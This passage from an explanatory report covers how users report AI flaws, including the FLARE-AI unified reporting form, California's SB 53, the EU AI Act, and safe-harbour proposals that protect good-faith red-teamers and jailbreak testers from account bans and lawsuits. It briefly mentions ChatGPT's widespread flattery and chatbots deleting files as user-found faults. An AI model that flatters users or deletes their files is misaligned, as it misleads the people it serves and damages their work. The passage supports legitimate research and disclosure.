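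Bounties usually deal with reports one at a time, and incident databases mostly collect news stories about many different systems. Social media combines complaints, but Dai and colleagues point out that it favours problems that make good posts. ChatGPT's flattery affected nearly everyone and was often funny, but posts about a fault that affects a few thousand speakers of one dialect might never spread. A company that counted reports by type could notice such a fault, although organised campaigns and changes in users' willingness to report would distort the counts.

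Some flaws affect several companies' models, and there is little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems, whose forms ranged from 7 fields to 53. Someone who wanted to warn a dozen organisations might need a day or more to fill in all the forms.

FLARE-AI replaces these with a single form. It has up to 30 questions, six of them required. Questions about malicious use, for example, appear only if such use seems possible. The reporter can download the result or send it to chosen developers, databases and security agencies. The form does not accept material involving child sexual abuse, which may be illegal even to submit as evidence, and directs the reporter to the proper authorities.

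When the tool opened in July 2026, it could deliver reports to only a few organisations, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026). It makes reporting easier, but it does not pay users for reports or require organisations to answer them.

Governments can impose such duties, as NHTSA does when it demands records from carmakers. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, lets members of the public report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to Counsel Stack, the report must give the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies. Few of the problems users find, such as flattery or deleted files, will qualify. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists far more serious incidents, such as loss of control of a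 model that causes death or injury. The public may not learn of the reports, because the law exempts them from California's Public Records Act, as CalMatters notes.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but most ordinary chatbots are not classed as high-risk. Article 85 lets anyone who suspects a breach of the Act complain to the national authority that enforces it. A wrong answer is not necessarily a breach, so neither article gives users a general way to get a faulty chatbot fixed.

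### Legal risks, bans and safe harbour

A user who tests a model's safeguards may break the company's terms of service. The company can close the account, and in the United States it might also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or the part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that covers getting round technical protections. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney have suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing works, and the artist lost hundreds of dollars in subscription fees.

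They proposed that companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue people who test in good faith, protect others' privacy, avoid damage and give it time to repair flaws, usually 90 days. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend their accounts, and would restore any that it suspended by mistake. Universities or other independent bodies could approve researchers in advance, or the company could run an open appeals process, so that it would not be the only judge of good faith.

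Companies worry that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection depends on what people did, so anyone who used a jailbreak to cause harm would lose it. But a company often has to act before it knows how someone will use an answer. Advance approval reduces that problem for academics but does little for curious users without an institution, who would benefit more from an appeals process.

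OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal. In January 2026 the bounty platform HackerOne published a standard safe harbour for AI. Companies that choose to adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing and to support researchers if someone else does, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

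Governments have moved more slowly. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research, but HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. Someone testing a chatbot for bias, for instance, may not be looking for a security flaw. In June 2024, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre wrote in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that Congress had encouraged protections for security research but not yet for AI safety research.

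Even a generous policy may not cover informal probing. Anthropic's policy defines good faith as testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable flaw, which might exclude someone who was just playing. Anonymous reporting would reduce the risk for such users, but only 3 of the 12 systems in the FLARE-AI survey allow it. A safe harbour also covers only the company's own claims, so it does not waive the rights of anyone else whom the testing harms.
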